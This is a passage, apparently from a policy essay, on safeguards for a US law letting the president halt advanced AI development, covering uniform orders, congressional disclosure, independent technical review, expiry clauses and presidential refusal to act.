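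A halt statute could make selective punishment harder by requiring every order to cover all developers above the threshold at the same time, including the government's own laboratories. It could forbid officials from exempting a company in return for a contract or political favour, or from copying the weights of a model whose training they had stopped. The president would have to publish the reasons for the order within a few days and give Congress the secret evidence. An independent technical body could review that evidence during the first 72 hours and end the order if it found no support for the claimed danger.

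Most of these safeguards would not delay a halt, because the order takes effect before it is reviewed. The technical body is riskier because it could end a justified halt by mistake, so Congress might limit its role to orders that the president issued without an agreement.

The expiry clause is probably the most important protection. If a halt order lapsed unless Congress voted to keep it, a president could not use a brief danger to control the industry for years. Under most American emergency law, the president can extend an emergency indefinitely by renewing it each year, and Congress in practice needs a veto-proof majority to end it. The Supreme Court noted in its tariff opinion that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still running, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis more than four decades ago.

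A president might also misuse the law by refusing to act, for example to protect a favoured company. A "duty" to act, copied from the 1890 tariff law, would bind the president only after he or she had made the necessary finding. Congress could reduce that discretion by making the finding automatic once the agreement's technical body had confirmed the danger, but then an international body would start an American halt, which many members of Congress would reject.
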